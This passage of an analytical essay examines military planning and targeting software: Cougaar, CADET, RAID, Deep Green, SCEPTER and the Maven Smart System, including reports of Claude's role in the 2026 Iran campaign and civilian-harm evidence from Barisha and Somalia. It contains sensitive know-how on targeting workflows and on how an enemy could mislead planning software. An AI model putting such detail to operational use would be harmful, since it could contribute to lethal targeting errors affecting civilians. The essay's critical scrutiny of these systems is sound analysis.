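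Cougaar Software sells this technology as cognitive computing. According to its *Our Technology Approach*, the agents plan, assess and decide much as people do, but never get tired. BBN had called Cougaar "a large-scale workflow engine" in a 2003 passage that Matthews quotes. That description fits Matthews's fuel tool better, because the tool's plugins followed procedures taken from Army doctrine. The tool resembled a human staff mainly in how it divided work among units. ActiveEdge may reason in more sophisticated ways, but calling it "cognitive" is not evidence that it does.

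In the 2015 essay *Artificial Intelligence and Concerns about its Military Applications*, Carrico accepts that some public concern about military AI is justified but attributes part of it to unfamiliarity with the technology. Carrico draws two distinctions to try to direct that concern.

The first distinction is between narrow AI, which works in a specific field, and general AI, which would work in all of them. Carrico associates general AI with decisions such as which target to engage, and expected it to be at least a decade away. His company's products were narrow AI. But his own examples weaken the link between general intelligence and lethal decisions. He describes Russian armed drones that automatically attack anything they classify as an "intruder", and compares them to landmines. A landmine needs no intelligence to kill, and a drone like this needs only narrow software, which can choose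 targets badly.

Carrico also distinguished autonomy at rest, in planning software, from autonomy in motion, in robots and vehicles. He took these terms from Pentagon studies and classed his company's products as autonomy at rest.

Carrico wanted a human in the loop in both cases. In his account, the computer generates and evaluates alternatives in seconds, which frees people for the judgements that need insight and creativity. An open letter of 28 July 2015, signed by nearly 3,000 AI and robotics researchers and by public figures including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, called for a "ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Carrico called this "sound advice" and urged governments to start work at once on an international agreement requiring human control of AI-enhanced weapons.

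Carrico had a commercial interest in which systems an agreement would restrict. A shorter version of the essay on Cougaar Software's website identifies him as the company's president and chief executive. An agreement limited to weapons would constrain companies that build armed robots but would not affect most planning software. That does not make his argument wrong, and he also asked the Pentagon to maintain human control of autonomy at rest. But the essay attributes most of the danger to machines in motion, while saying that the potential power of AI in planning "cannot be overestimated". If planning software is that powerful, its mistakes could also be serious.

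### Is software at rest the safer kind?

A plan harms nobody until someone carries it out, and people may have hours to find a mistake in it, as they did with DART's schedules. But a drone that misidentifies a farmer as a soldier could kill him before anyone has reviewed the error.

The distinction classifies software by where it operates, which is a poor guide to how much it decides. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, defines autonomy as the delegation of a decision. An autonomous system must be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action". Planning software can meet that definition without moving anything. The board also proposed research on planning air operations autonomously, and an air plan can determine which targets aircraft attack.

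A supply plan can narrow a commander's options when lives are at stake. Suppose the same battalion needs the 18,000 gallons to go around a town, but only 6,000 to take a shorter route through it. The two borrowed trucks can deliver 6,000 gallons by noon, in time for the attack at 16:00. After the loss of the depot, the software marks the longer route "unsupportable" and the route through the town "supportable". The commander approves the only plan that appears possible, and the battalion fights its way through streets full of civilians.

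A person approved the attack, and the software did not control any weapons. But if the attack had started an hour later, the battalion could have gone around the town. Nobody weighed the military disadvantage of waiting against the danger to civilians, because the software had treated the 16:00 start time as fixed. Matthews's prototype sent planners the reasons for a shortfall along with its alerts, which might have led someone to question the start time. A display that showed only red and green would have hidden the option to wait.

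A target list can narrow an officer's choice more directly. If software searches 400 buildings and sends 40 to the staff as suspected weapons stores, an officer can reject any of the 40, but needs time and some evidence besides the software's description to do that well. Otherwise the decision about which buildings to attack may be largely made before the officer sees the list.

Carrico could reply that human staffs also narrow a commander's choices, as when a logistics officer calls a route unsupportable. This is true, and software may be more consistent than a tired officer. But the commander can ask the officer what would happen if the attack started at 17:00. With software, the commander can test this only if the designers have made the assumed start time visible and easy to change. One faulty rule can also affect every headquarters that uses the software.

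Motion is not a reliable sign of danger either. The Defense Science Board uses Amazon to illustrate both autonomy at rest (its product recommendations) and autonomy in motion (its automated packing line). The packing line poses less of a threat to life than software that recommends bombing targets, even though such software is autonomy at rest.

Cougaar Software's work spans both autonomy at rest and autonomy in motion. Carrico writes that the company's planning systems can help people control machines in motion, and it now markets ActiveEdge for robotics as well as decision support. In 2016 it won Army work on automating ammunition supply points. Cougaar Software's *Cougaar's Agent Technology Chosen for Intelligent Supervisory Control of Automation* says this work will coordinate manned and unmanned operations. An unmanned forklift that moves shells around a depot is autonomy in motion,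 while software that chose which artillery unit received those shells first would be autonomy at rest. The software would have more influence than the forklift over where the shells landed.

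## RAID and Deep Green: predicting the enemy and proposing plans

DART and Cougaar planned the movement of a force's own ships, trucks and fuel. The enemy appeared in those plans only as a source of sudden losses, such as the attack on the northern fuel depot. To plan a battle, a staff must also estimate how the enemy will respond to each move, while the enemy tries to make that estimate wrong. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015) calls this adversarial reasoning and uses an Army planning tool as its example.

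### CADET: from a sketch to a detailed plan

Kott, Budd and colleagues built the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) around 2000. It turned a commander's rough concept into hundreds of tasks and wargamed the result, a job that normally takes three or four officers between two and eight hours. Their 2016 paper, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations*, explains how the software did this.

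An officer entered the commander's sketch as 2 to 20 high-level tasks, such as "this battalion seizes that hill". CADET broke these down using rules based on expert knowledge. It added 10 to 20 smaller tasks at a time. It assigned each one a unit, a time and a route, and estimated losses and the use of fuel and ammunition, before adding the next batch. It could produce a plan of up to 500 tasks in about 20 seconds on a laptop.

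Officers could state what they expected the enemy to do, and CADET's rules added further enemy reactions. For example, when one unit had to pass through another's defensive line to attack, both were crowded together and vulnerable, so CADET checked whether any enemy artillery was in range. If so, it added an enemy bombardment to the plan, followed by tasks for finding the enemy guns and firing back. CADET stopped at action, reaction and counteraction because the developers found that further steps added detail but were too uncertain to be useful.

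CADET did not compare the enemy's alternatives at each step, so it might predict a bombardment that would expose the enemy's guns to certain destruction. Kott and colleagues concede that an intelligent enemy would avoid such a move, and that much of the plan would then be wrong. They accepted this in return for speed and reasoning that officers could follow. When two tasks conflicted, CADET finished the plan anyway and highlighted the conflict, since a commander might decide to accept the risk.

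To compare CADET with human staffs, the developers took five brigade attacks from past Army exercises and the plans that staffs had drawn up for them. CADET produced each of its plans in under two minutes, and a retired officer then spent about 20 minutes on each one, changing 2 or 3 per cent of the entries. The developers estimated that each human plan had taken about 16 person-hours. They then prepared every plan in two styles, one that looked machine-made and one that looked human, with spelling mistakes. Nine judges, mostly serving officers, each graded four plans without knowing where they came from.

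CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans 4.4, on a scale where 5 stood for typical current work. Kott and colleagues conclude that CADET saved time without loss of quality. The evidence that it saved time is much better than the evidence on quality. The grades varied widely, and with about 18 reviews on each side, the true gap could have been a full point in either direction. The judges also graded the plans on paper, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have worked in battle.

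Officers had trouble reading CADET's plans, even though the software used the Army's standard layout, a grid with time across the top and types of activity down the side. Kott and colleagues suggest that the grid is good shorthand for people who worked out the plan themselves but doesn't explain the reasoning well to anyone else. That is a problem if a commander has to approve the plan, because the staff may have to check 500 tasks that the software produced in 20 seconds.

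### RAID: estimating what the enemy intends

CADET's users had to supply the main outline of the enemy's plan. DARPA's Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making programme (RAID), which ran from 2004 to 2008, tried to infer it from reports during the battle. RAID focused on infantry fighting guerrillas in a city, as US troops had done in Mogadishu and Fallujah. *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes software that estimated intentions, searched through possible moves and looked for deception.

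RAID used a network of linked probabilities to estimate a group's emotional state from its behaviour, and its goals from that emotional state. It also simulated many "ghost" versions of the group, compared them with the group's behaviour so far, and ran them forward to predict what the group might do next.

When predicting movements, RAID treated the battle as a game in which each side's best move depends on the other's. Ownby and Kott put the complexity of their test problems at 10 to the power of 10,700, so no computer could examine every sequence. RAID used a few rules of thumb to pick out promising sequences of move and countermove. To predict the enemy, it had to assume what its own side would do, so the search also produced recommendations for the commander.

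The deception software compared what the enemy would give up to carry out a trick with what it would gain if the trick worked. Suppose three enemy teams gather in plain view north of a government building. If they give up little by doing this and could draw the defenders away from the south entrance, the software might flag a possible feint.

In one test, RAID identified an enemy team on the commander's flank as "cowardly". The commander decided not to reinforce that side and kept advancing, and the team never attacked. But the organisers had told certain enemy teams which emotions to act out, so the software had a correct answer to find. In real combat, a fighter who hangs back may be frightened, short of ammunition or waiting for a better moment.

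### RAID against a human staff

In two experiments in 2005, DARPA compared how commanders performed with RAID and with four experienced staff. Each commander fought the same simulated battle both ways, several days apart and in varying order. The commander had 18 four-person teams and five armoured vehicles. Five experienced wargamers controlled the enemy's 20 three-person teams and did not know whether they were playing against RAID or the staff. A game lasted about two hours, with new predictions every 15 minutes. The scores reflected progress towards the objective, enemy deaths, and losses among friendly troops and civilians.

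RAID's side scored higher in 11 of the 18 pairs of games. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in four. In the second experiment, Ownby and Kott give the statistical significance of RAID's lead as 81 per cent, below the 95 per cent that researchers usually expect. RAID did better at predicting where enemy teams would go, with an average error half that of the staff.

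These early games were unusually favourable to prediction because both sides could see every fighter on the map. The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations. This helped the researchers measure the quality of the advice, but the games could not show whether a commander would notice bad advice.

Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report later games in which each side began with information on only 20 to 25 per cent of the other's force. They compared RAID's estimates of enemy positions with those of a staff that received the same information. They measured the error in each set of estimates as the radius at which circles around the estimated positions contained half of the actual enemy.

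| Measure | Information about the enemy | RAID | Staff of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, second 2005 experiment | Complete | 75.5 | 72.3 |
| Enemy feints identified, out of nine | Complete | 4 | 3 |
| Estimates with an error of 50 metres or less | Partial | 33.9% | 9.6% |
| Error that 60% of estimates did not exceed | Partial | 76 metres | 115 metres |

The results with partial information are the best evidence for RAID, but the measure leaves out the half of the enemy outside the circles. Suppose RAID locates 10 of 20 teams to within 60 metres and misses the rest. Its score is the same whether the missing teams are just outside the circles or in ambush a kilometre away. Kott and Milks acknowledge that a different cut-off could change the conclusions. The staff also produced new estimates only about every 15 minutes, while the computer logged RAID's every minute, which may have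 favoured the software.

The Army later tested RAID with soldiers at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey, where a company commander used it in a command vehicle and a battalion staff used it at headquarters. Kott and Milks write that the Army was "in the process of adopting" RAID for its intelligence and command systems. Their sources are an interview with Kott and an article by him, from 2007 and 2008. This is evidence that the Army was interested, but it does not establish that soldiers used RAID in operations.

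### Deep Green: preparing for many futures

DARPA's Deep Green programme began in 2008 and focused on brigades and battalions. Its manager, Colonel John Surdu, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned plans before anyone could carry them out. In AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*, Surdu describes surprise as the point at which a commander has no options left. Deep Green was meant to help commanders prepare many options and keep planning during the fight.

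Officers would still draft the options, drawing a plan on a screen while explaining it aloud. A component called the Commander's Associate would convert the drawing and speech into a plan the software could simulate. Shephard Media's *DARPA draws upon Adapx for C2 solution* reports a $1.8 million contract for speech and sketch interfaces. Working out what the commander meant was harder than recognising the symbols. If a commander drew an arrow from a battalion to a bridge, the software would have to work out whether the battalion should seize, destroy or cross the bridge.

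Another component, Blitzkrieg, simulated how the plans of both sides might play out. Surdu wanted it to generate qualitatively different futures, whereas conventional models run the same battle many times to estimate the spread of casualties. One side might collapse, or it might pull back and leave the other to decide whether to pursue, or both might suffer heavy losses and regroup. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* adds that these futures should be feasible "even if not expected by human users".

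*Hybrid Qualitative Simulation of Military Operations*, by Hinrichs, Forbus and colleagues, describes SimPath, a simulator that predicts how opposing plans could play out. SimPath took three plans for each side, which made nine pairings. For each pairing, it worked out where opposing units could come within range of each other and whether they could be there at the same time. It treated each such meeting as a separate fight and listed the possible outcomes, then estimated their probabilities by running each situation 1,000 times with random variation.

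SimPath calculated losses with Lanchester's equations, in which the rate at which a side destroys enemy vehicles equals its number of vehicles multiplied by the lethality of each. Ten tanks that each destroy 0.02 enemy vehicles a minute would destroy one every five minutes. The lethality figure reflects terrain and visibility, but someone has to decide how much difference they make.

The last main component, Crystal Ball, controlled the simulator and compared its futures with reports from the battle. It would warn the commander when a bad outcome was becoming more likely or a decision was approaching. *Real-time Futures Graph Tracking Visualization and Analysis Tool* (Fahey, 2011) describes a tracker that estimated which plan the enemy was following and updated the estimate as reports came in.

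Suppose the staff have drawn up three possible enemy plans for a crossroads and think the enemy is 60 per cent likely to stand firm, 30 per cent likely to withdraw and 10 per cent likely to counterattack. A scout then reports trucks driving away. The chance of such a report is 10 per cent if the enemy is standing firm, 60 per cent if it is withdrawing and 30 per cent if it is preparing a counterattack. Multiplying each plan's probability by the chance of the report gives 6, 18 and 3 per cent. Dividing each by their total, 27 per cent, gives new probabilities of 22, 67 and 11 per cent.

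The tracker could choose only among plans that the staff had drawn up. If the enemy staged a false retreat that nobody had thought of, the three probabilities would still add up to 100 per cent, and withdrawal would look like the best explanation.

### How futures multiply

Each of nine pairings of plans might lead to a series of fights. In each fight, the enemy withdraws (70 per cent), holds its ground (26 per cent) or counterattacks (4 per cent). These figures are also invented. The number of possible futures triples with each fight. If the brigade might also run out of ammunition in any fight, the number grows sixfold each time.

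| Fights so far | Three outcomes per fight | Ammunition included | Counterattacks removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 54 | 18 |
| 2 | 81 | 324 | 36 |
| 3 | 243 | 1,944 | 72 |

Hinrichs and colleagues ran into this problem with fuel and ammunition. At every step, the simulator generated the possibility that each unit might run out, so they left both out of the model, although Fahey's later account includes ammunition as a variable. They also simulated fights separately when one could not affect the other, which cut the number of final situations 17-fold on average. Removing very unlikely outcomes usually eliminated another third to a half of the situations.

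In the example, a rule that removes any outcome below 5 per cent cuts 243 futures to 72. The rule removes counterattacks, which have a 4 per cent chance in each fight, but the chance of at least one in three fights is 1 − 0.96³, or about 12 per cent. A counterattack may also be the outcome the brigade most needs to prepare for. The 4 per cent figure might depend on an assumption that the enemy's reserve is two hours away. If the reserve is in the next valley, the real chance could be far higher, but the software has already deleted the futures that include a counterattack.

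Another contractor's team designed its system to give more computing power to the most likely futures. *A Multi Threaded and Resolution Approach to Simulated Futures Evaluation*, by Pratt, Franceschini and colleagues, describes a "branch-chooser" that could cut off a future or choose how much detail to simulate. An unlikely future might therefore be kept but simulated only roughly. The designers could have protected unlikely futures with severe consequences, but someone would then have had to decide what counted as severe.

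Outside evaluators tested SimPath in 2009. It simulated nine pairings in under two minutes, against a target of half an hour. Military experts rated its behaviour acceptable in 12 of 28 short test cases, partially acceptable in 14 and unacceptable in two. One of the two unacceptable cases involved decision points, where a plan branches according to a commander's choice. In larger tests, some units did not move because SimPath could not handle those choices. This gap was serious because the programme was meant to warn commanders about coming decisions.

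### How Deep Green ended

DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2011) included $4.2 million for Deep Green in 2012. The money would help build the technology into the Army's command systems and test it against "a live, intelligent enemy". The next year's exhibit (2012) showed no spending on Deep Green in 2012 and listed the programme as complete, with its technologies transferred to the Army. It also gave a lower figure for 2011, $5.6 million instead of $13.7 million. DARPA had planned both virtual and live field exercises for 2011 but reported only virtual ones.

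DARPA did not explain why it dropped the final test. Congress had cut the wider budget line by about $35 million for 2012, which may have contributed. DARPA also said that Deep Green had "radically reduced" planning time, without giving a figure, and that it now covered counter-insurgency. Hinrichs and colleagues had warned that counter-insurgency violated their simulator's assumptions about clear tasks, known allegiances and short time-scales. A live test could have shown how far the developers had overcome these problems.

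### SCEPTER: letting software propose the plan

Deep Green simulated plans that people had drawn, but in a later DARPA programme, SCEPTER (Strategic Chaos Engine for Planning, Tactics, Experimentation and Resiliency), software devises the plans. In 2023, BAE Systems announced an $8.3 million contract for the work, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to develop computer-aided battle planning to find opportunities and weaknesses* reports another $12 million for the second phase.

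SCEPTER finds plans by simulation, whereas a language model drafts them from patterns in text. According to DARPA's *SCEPTER*, simulated agents pursue goals without a script, so they may discover courses of action that people would not consider. DARPA gives speeds of 10,000 to 100,000 times real time for scenarios with up to 10,000 agents. At the higher speed, a ten-day campaign takes about nine seconds to simulate. The developers reach these speeds by simplifying the models, for example by letting units affect only others nearby. More detailed simulators and human reviewers then check a few of the best plans.

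A search through many thousands of plans tends to favour those that benefit from mistakes in the simplified model. If the model lets trucks cross a marsh at road speed, for example, plans that go through the marsh will look excellent and may fill the shortlist. A detailed simulator can reject those plans, but it won't test sound plans that were left off the shortlist.

In a related call for proposals, DARPA asks for simplified models that can judge plans 100,000 times faster than real time. DARPA (2025) specifies, in answers to questions about such models, that their error should be "bounded". This would limit the problem if the bound held for the unusual plans that a search is likely to find. DARPA's account of SCEPTER includes no results comparing it with human planners, so the older CADET and RAID experiments are better evidence of how such software compares with a staff.

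### Is war too irregular to predict?

Some of the planners whom CADET's developers interviewed opposed automating their work because they considered tactical planning more art than science. Others expected software to produce simplistic plans that an enemy could anticipate. Hinrichs and colleagues accept part of the criticism. They write that numerical models of combat are far less accurate than models in engineering because combat involves so many factors, some of them psychological.

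The enemy can also adapt by learning what the software looks for and staging it. Kott and Milks warn that an opponent can steer the software towards errors that the opponent can partly predict, and that relying on the resulting estimate could be catastrophic.

Surdu answers that a commander does not need to know which future will happen if an option is ready for each. Staffs traditionally prepare only one or two courses of action, so software that helps them explore more could be useful even if many of its predictions are wrong. In a separate experiment at Fort Leavenworth, a team of officers using CADET and other aids planned much faster than a team working by hand and produced plans of similar quality. Kott and colleagues found no evidence that the aids encouraged planning by formula, and suggest that officers could use them to explore unconventional ideas.

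The experiment supports that suggestion only indirectly. Kott and colleagues report that the officers finished sooner, but not that they considered more options or that an enemy found their plans harder to anticipate. RAID's war games provide some evidence against the charge that such software is predictable, since the enemy players could not tell whether they faced software or a human staff. But a real enemy might face the same software in dozens of battles and have time to learn its patterns.

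The case for using software to widen options is strongest when the software only adds possibilities. A warning about an attack along a river can be useful even if the chance is one in 50, because the staff can post a lookout there. But if the software hides attacks it rates as unlikely, its usefulness depends on the predictions that critics distrust.

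## The Maven Smart System: from raw data to proposed targets

DARPA built RAID and Deep Green to predict an enemy's next moves. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 because American drones recorded more video than analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System grew out of that project and now supports most of the targeting cycle, the staff process of finding a possible target, checking and approving it, striking it and assessing the result.

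In 2022 the satellite company Maxar told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* also quotes Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Maven in its early years, as saying that staffs used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

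People use "Maven" to mean either a set of computer vision models that find and label objects in images, or the Maven Smart System. The Smart System is a platform, built by the data company Palantir, that displays those detections alongside other intelligence and lets users act on them. Most published accuracy figures are for the models, and most claims about speed are about the platform.

### Early trials

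Google was the project's first major technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Cukor then turned to Palantir. The models were already in the field by then. According to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, the team sent its first product to the Middle East in December 2017, for use on video from small reconnaissance drones.

The team also tried its models in Somalia. Katrina Manson, a journalist who published a history of the project in 2026, describes the results in an interview, Hendrix's *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The software processed each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered on and off. It also marked far too many objects, and the analysts soon stopped using it. The team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to help the analysts adjust it. Eventually the software detected a person hiding in bushes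 whom no analyst had noticed. This won over some sceptics, though Manson says the technology was "extremely shonky for years after that".

In August 2020 the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps fired on a tank that the software had found and people had confirmed. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), which reproduces part of a Bloomberg article, calls this the first time American soldiers struck a target that an AI program had located and identified. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the test "did not go especially well". The corps had nonetheless made the system central to its targeting by 2022.

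### How a target moves through the system

CSIS uses public demonstrations and Palantir documents to describe the software's workflow. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* explains the human role in the process, and *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the XVIII Airborne Corps used the system in exercises. Together, these sources give roughly the following sequence.

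| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Combines satellite, drone, radar and signals data with existing databases | A commander asks for targeting options |
| Detect | Labels possible targets and draws a yellow box around each | Analysts confirm or reject the labels |
| Fuse | Shows detections, friendly forces and protected sites on one map | Analysts compare the sources |
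| Nominate | Stores possible targets and helps sort them | Staff select targets, and a lawyer advises the commander |
| Pair | Ranks available aircraft or artillery by time, distance and fuel | A specialist matches the weapon to the target |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses it |
| Strike | Sends the order to the unit | The unit carries out the attack |
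| Assess | Displays new imagery and stores damage reports | Analysts judge the damage and whether to strike again |

Developers train the detection models on images in which people have labelled the objects. Training a single algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book.

Suppose a drone films a truck beside a farm, and the model labels the truck a rocket launcher. An analyst has to decide whether the long object on the back is a launch tube or an irrigation pipe. A clinic 300 metres away will appear on the map only if someone has recorded it as a protected site. The software might then rank a drone six minutes away above an artillery battery that is out of range. A commander who approves the strike has seen a label, a map and a list of weapons, each of which depends on earlier work by software and people.

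A person is involved in every step, but if the model misses a launcher behind a barn, no yellow box appears around it for anyone to accept or reject.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, says staffs previously used eight or nine systems for this work and moved detections between them by hand. Putting everything in one system removes copying errors and delays, but it may also remove some chances to notice a mistake, because a person has to look at a target's coordinates to retype them.

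### What Claude did in 2026

Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Claude, Anthropic's language model, to classified networks, and CSIS writes that Claude then powered the Smart System's language tools. After the war with Iran began, accounts of Claude's role conflicted.

Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the combined system let commanders generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One describes Claude as an add-on that helped other models work together, like "a sophisticated interface" for the human operator, and reports that Claude did not directly recommend targets.

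The two accounts may partly describe the same thing. Suppose an officer asks for every missile battery that has moved since yesterday, most urgent first. Computer vision has already found the batteries, and a database holds their positions. Claude could turn the request into a search and present the results. One observer might describe Claude as an interface, while another might say it produced a ranked target list. The important distinction is whether Claude applied a ranking rule that someone else had written or judged the batteries' importance itself, and neither account makes this clear.

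Defense One reached its conclusion partly because much of Maven is older than any language model. This shows that Maven can work without Claude, but not how much users relied on Claude once they had it. CSIS gives some reason to think Claude's role could be larger. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that language models could help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Batir left government in 2025 and was describing what such models could do, rather than what Claude did in Iran.

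The best evidence is that Claude helped people search, summarise and sort intelligence, including intelligence about targets. Separate computer vision models found objects in imagery. None of these accounts describes Claude approving a strike or firing a weapon, and Pentagon policy required a person to select every target. The Pentagon has since moved to replace Claude because of a contract dispute with Anthropic.

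### How accurate are the detections?

In the best-known comparison, reported by Bloomberg in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts (summarised in *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*).

Other figures vary widely with the setting. Trajectory Magazine reports about 80 per cent accuracy after a week of trials in the Middle East. *Point, click, destroy* gives a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan but 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people stood out less against green jungle than they had against dusty ground. In Ukraine, the models struggled with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), citing Manson's book, reports that the first models scored below 30 per cent in unfamiliar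 terrain, and at times below 10 per cent.

These figures are old for computer vision, and current models may be much better. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which ran Maven's computer vision work, had accredited one of Maven's models under formal evaluation criteria. The article gives no accuracy figure.

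A single percentage also doesn't distinguish between missing a real target and marking something harmless. Suppose an area contains 50 rocket launchers and 5,000 civilian trucks. The model finds 60 per cent of the launchers, which is 30, and mistakes 2 per cent of the trucks for launchers, which is 100. More than three-quarters of its 130 yellow boxes are around civilian trucks. If analysts judge 84 per cent of the boxes correctly, they keep 25 launchers and 16 trucks. The number of trucks and the 2 per cent error rate are invented, but whenever real targets are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false detections than correct ones.

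Fusion is supposed to help with this. If intercepted radio traffic also points to a launcher at the same spot, the truck is much less likely to be a farmer's. Fusion works best when the sources are prone to different errors and someone has time to compare the sources.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The most widely quoted measure of Maven's value is that 20 people can now do targeting work that took 2,000 in 2003. It comes from Probasco, who interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended a development exercise in June 2023. She writes that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its cell, matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the invasion of Iraq. The earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

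That is strong evidence that the software saves labour, but it compares one corps in exercises with a headquarters at war. It is also unclear whether all 2,000 people worked in the cell or some supported it from elsewhere. The modern cell has outside support too, since at least 21 companies helped develop the system. Probasco withheld operational details because the system was in use, so readers cannot check what "performance" covered. She does not report how often either cell chose a wrong target.

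Army leaders hoped the system would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If 20 people divided the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. If they worked in pairs and both people had to agree, each pair would have 36 seconds. Some decisions are easy, such as dismissing an obvious bus, but the average leaves little time for hard ones.

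### The war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign against Iran, began on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In a partial breakdown, Klare lists over 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air defence targets and 1,450 sites in Iran's industrial base.

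These totals measure the campaign more than the software. Defense One notes that intelligence staffs build databases of thousands of possible targets, and this work begins before a conflict. The number struck also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are available. Manson told Hendrix that the first day's thousand targets did not "have to be because of AI". GZERO Media (2026) reports her estimate that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from 1,000 a day to 5,000. If so, the system could process far more targets than US forces struck on an average day.

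The war increased demand for the system. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that it had about 50,000 users in January and over 100,000 by September. Not all of them choose targets, since the platform also handles documents, briefings and intelligence sharing. SCSP's *Sensing the Threat* (2026) criticises US intelligence and defence organisations for still relying mainly on people, rather than software, to study imagery.

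### Barisha: a correct detection and a disputed strike

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm worker named Barakat was travelling home with two friends. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports, based on Manson's book, that Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack, which killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

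The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle, but an accuracy score for finding vehicles does not measure whether it can tell if the people inside are fighters. A person decided to attack. The public record does not establish what else the commander knew or how much time there was to find out, so the case cannot show that a more careful check would have prevented the strike. It does show how a detection can start a chain of events that would otherwise not have begun.

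### What the Somalia figures can show

Shabibi also examined US strikes in Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published jointly by the Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars, compares Airwars's records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. Bot Mutiny summarises the figures.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
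| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from roughly nine out of 64 to 31 or slightly more out of 153, but chance alone could produce a gap of that size about one time in four.

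The counts rely largely on local reports. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* includes civilian deaths from declared or likely US strikes if Airwars grades the reporting as fair or US forces have confirmed the deaths. Airwars estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007, while US forces have confirmed five. The true number remains in dispute, and the low official count does not make the Airwars estimate wrong.

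Deciding what caused the rise is harder. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) dates a loosening of the strike rules in Somalia to March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived. Commanders had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The Trump administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased the number of strikes and the harm from each, even without AI.

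Manson's account adds another reason for doubt, because if analysts quickly stopped using the first models, those models can have had little effect on strikes early in the "after" period. To isolate Maven's influence, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, but the Pentagon rarely discloses this and may not always know. After a US strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI was involved. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that the same spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes for which it had used AI.

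Shabibi acknowledges these limits and does not claim to prove that Maven caused the deaths. The analysis is more useful as evidence against the claim that AI made targeting safer, because civilian harm did not fall after Maven came into use. However, the same rule changes could have hidden an improvement.

### The case for speed and precision

Supporters of the system argue that speed is itself a military advantage. US officials told reporters that choosing new targets quickly in Iran kept the enemy from rebuilding its forces. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the NGA, said that one targeting cell had cut the time from detection to attack "from hours to minutes" in an exercise (Breaking Defense, 2025).

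Speed can also make a strike more precise. A mobile launcher may drive away within an hour, and a missile aimed at its old position could hit whoever has arrived since. Better record-keeping helps too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe staffs passing around separate spreadsheets of target and no-strike lists. If one headquarters removes a building from the target list and another works from an old copy, the second may still attack it. A shared, current list would prevent that error. Palantir told the Intercept and Airwars that its technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

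These benefits are plausible, but the public evidence is much better for speed than for precision. CSIS asserts that the system speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor", but the measurements it cites cover output and staff numbers. Testing that claim would require counts of wrong targets with and without the software, under similar rules. A shared database can also spread mistakes as efficiently as corrections, because every user sees the same record even when it is outdated. The strike on the school in Minab later drew attention to this danger.

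Much depends on whether commanders use the minutes they save to re-check doubtful targets or to take on more targets. GZERO Media reports Manson's view that the ability to cross-check is "quietly eroding". Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who favour wider use of these tools, list pressure to cut time and staff among the main risks.

### Extending the method to ammunition and aircraft

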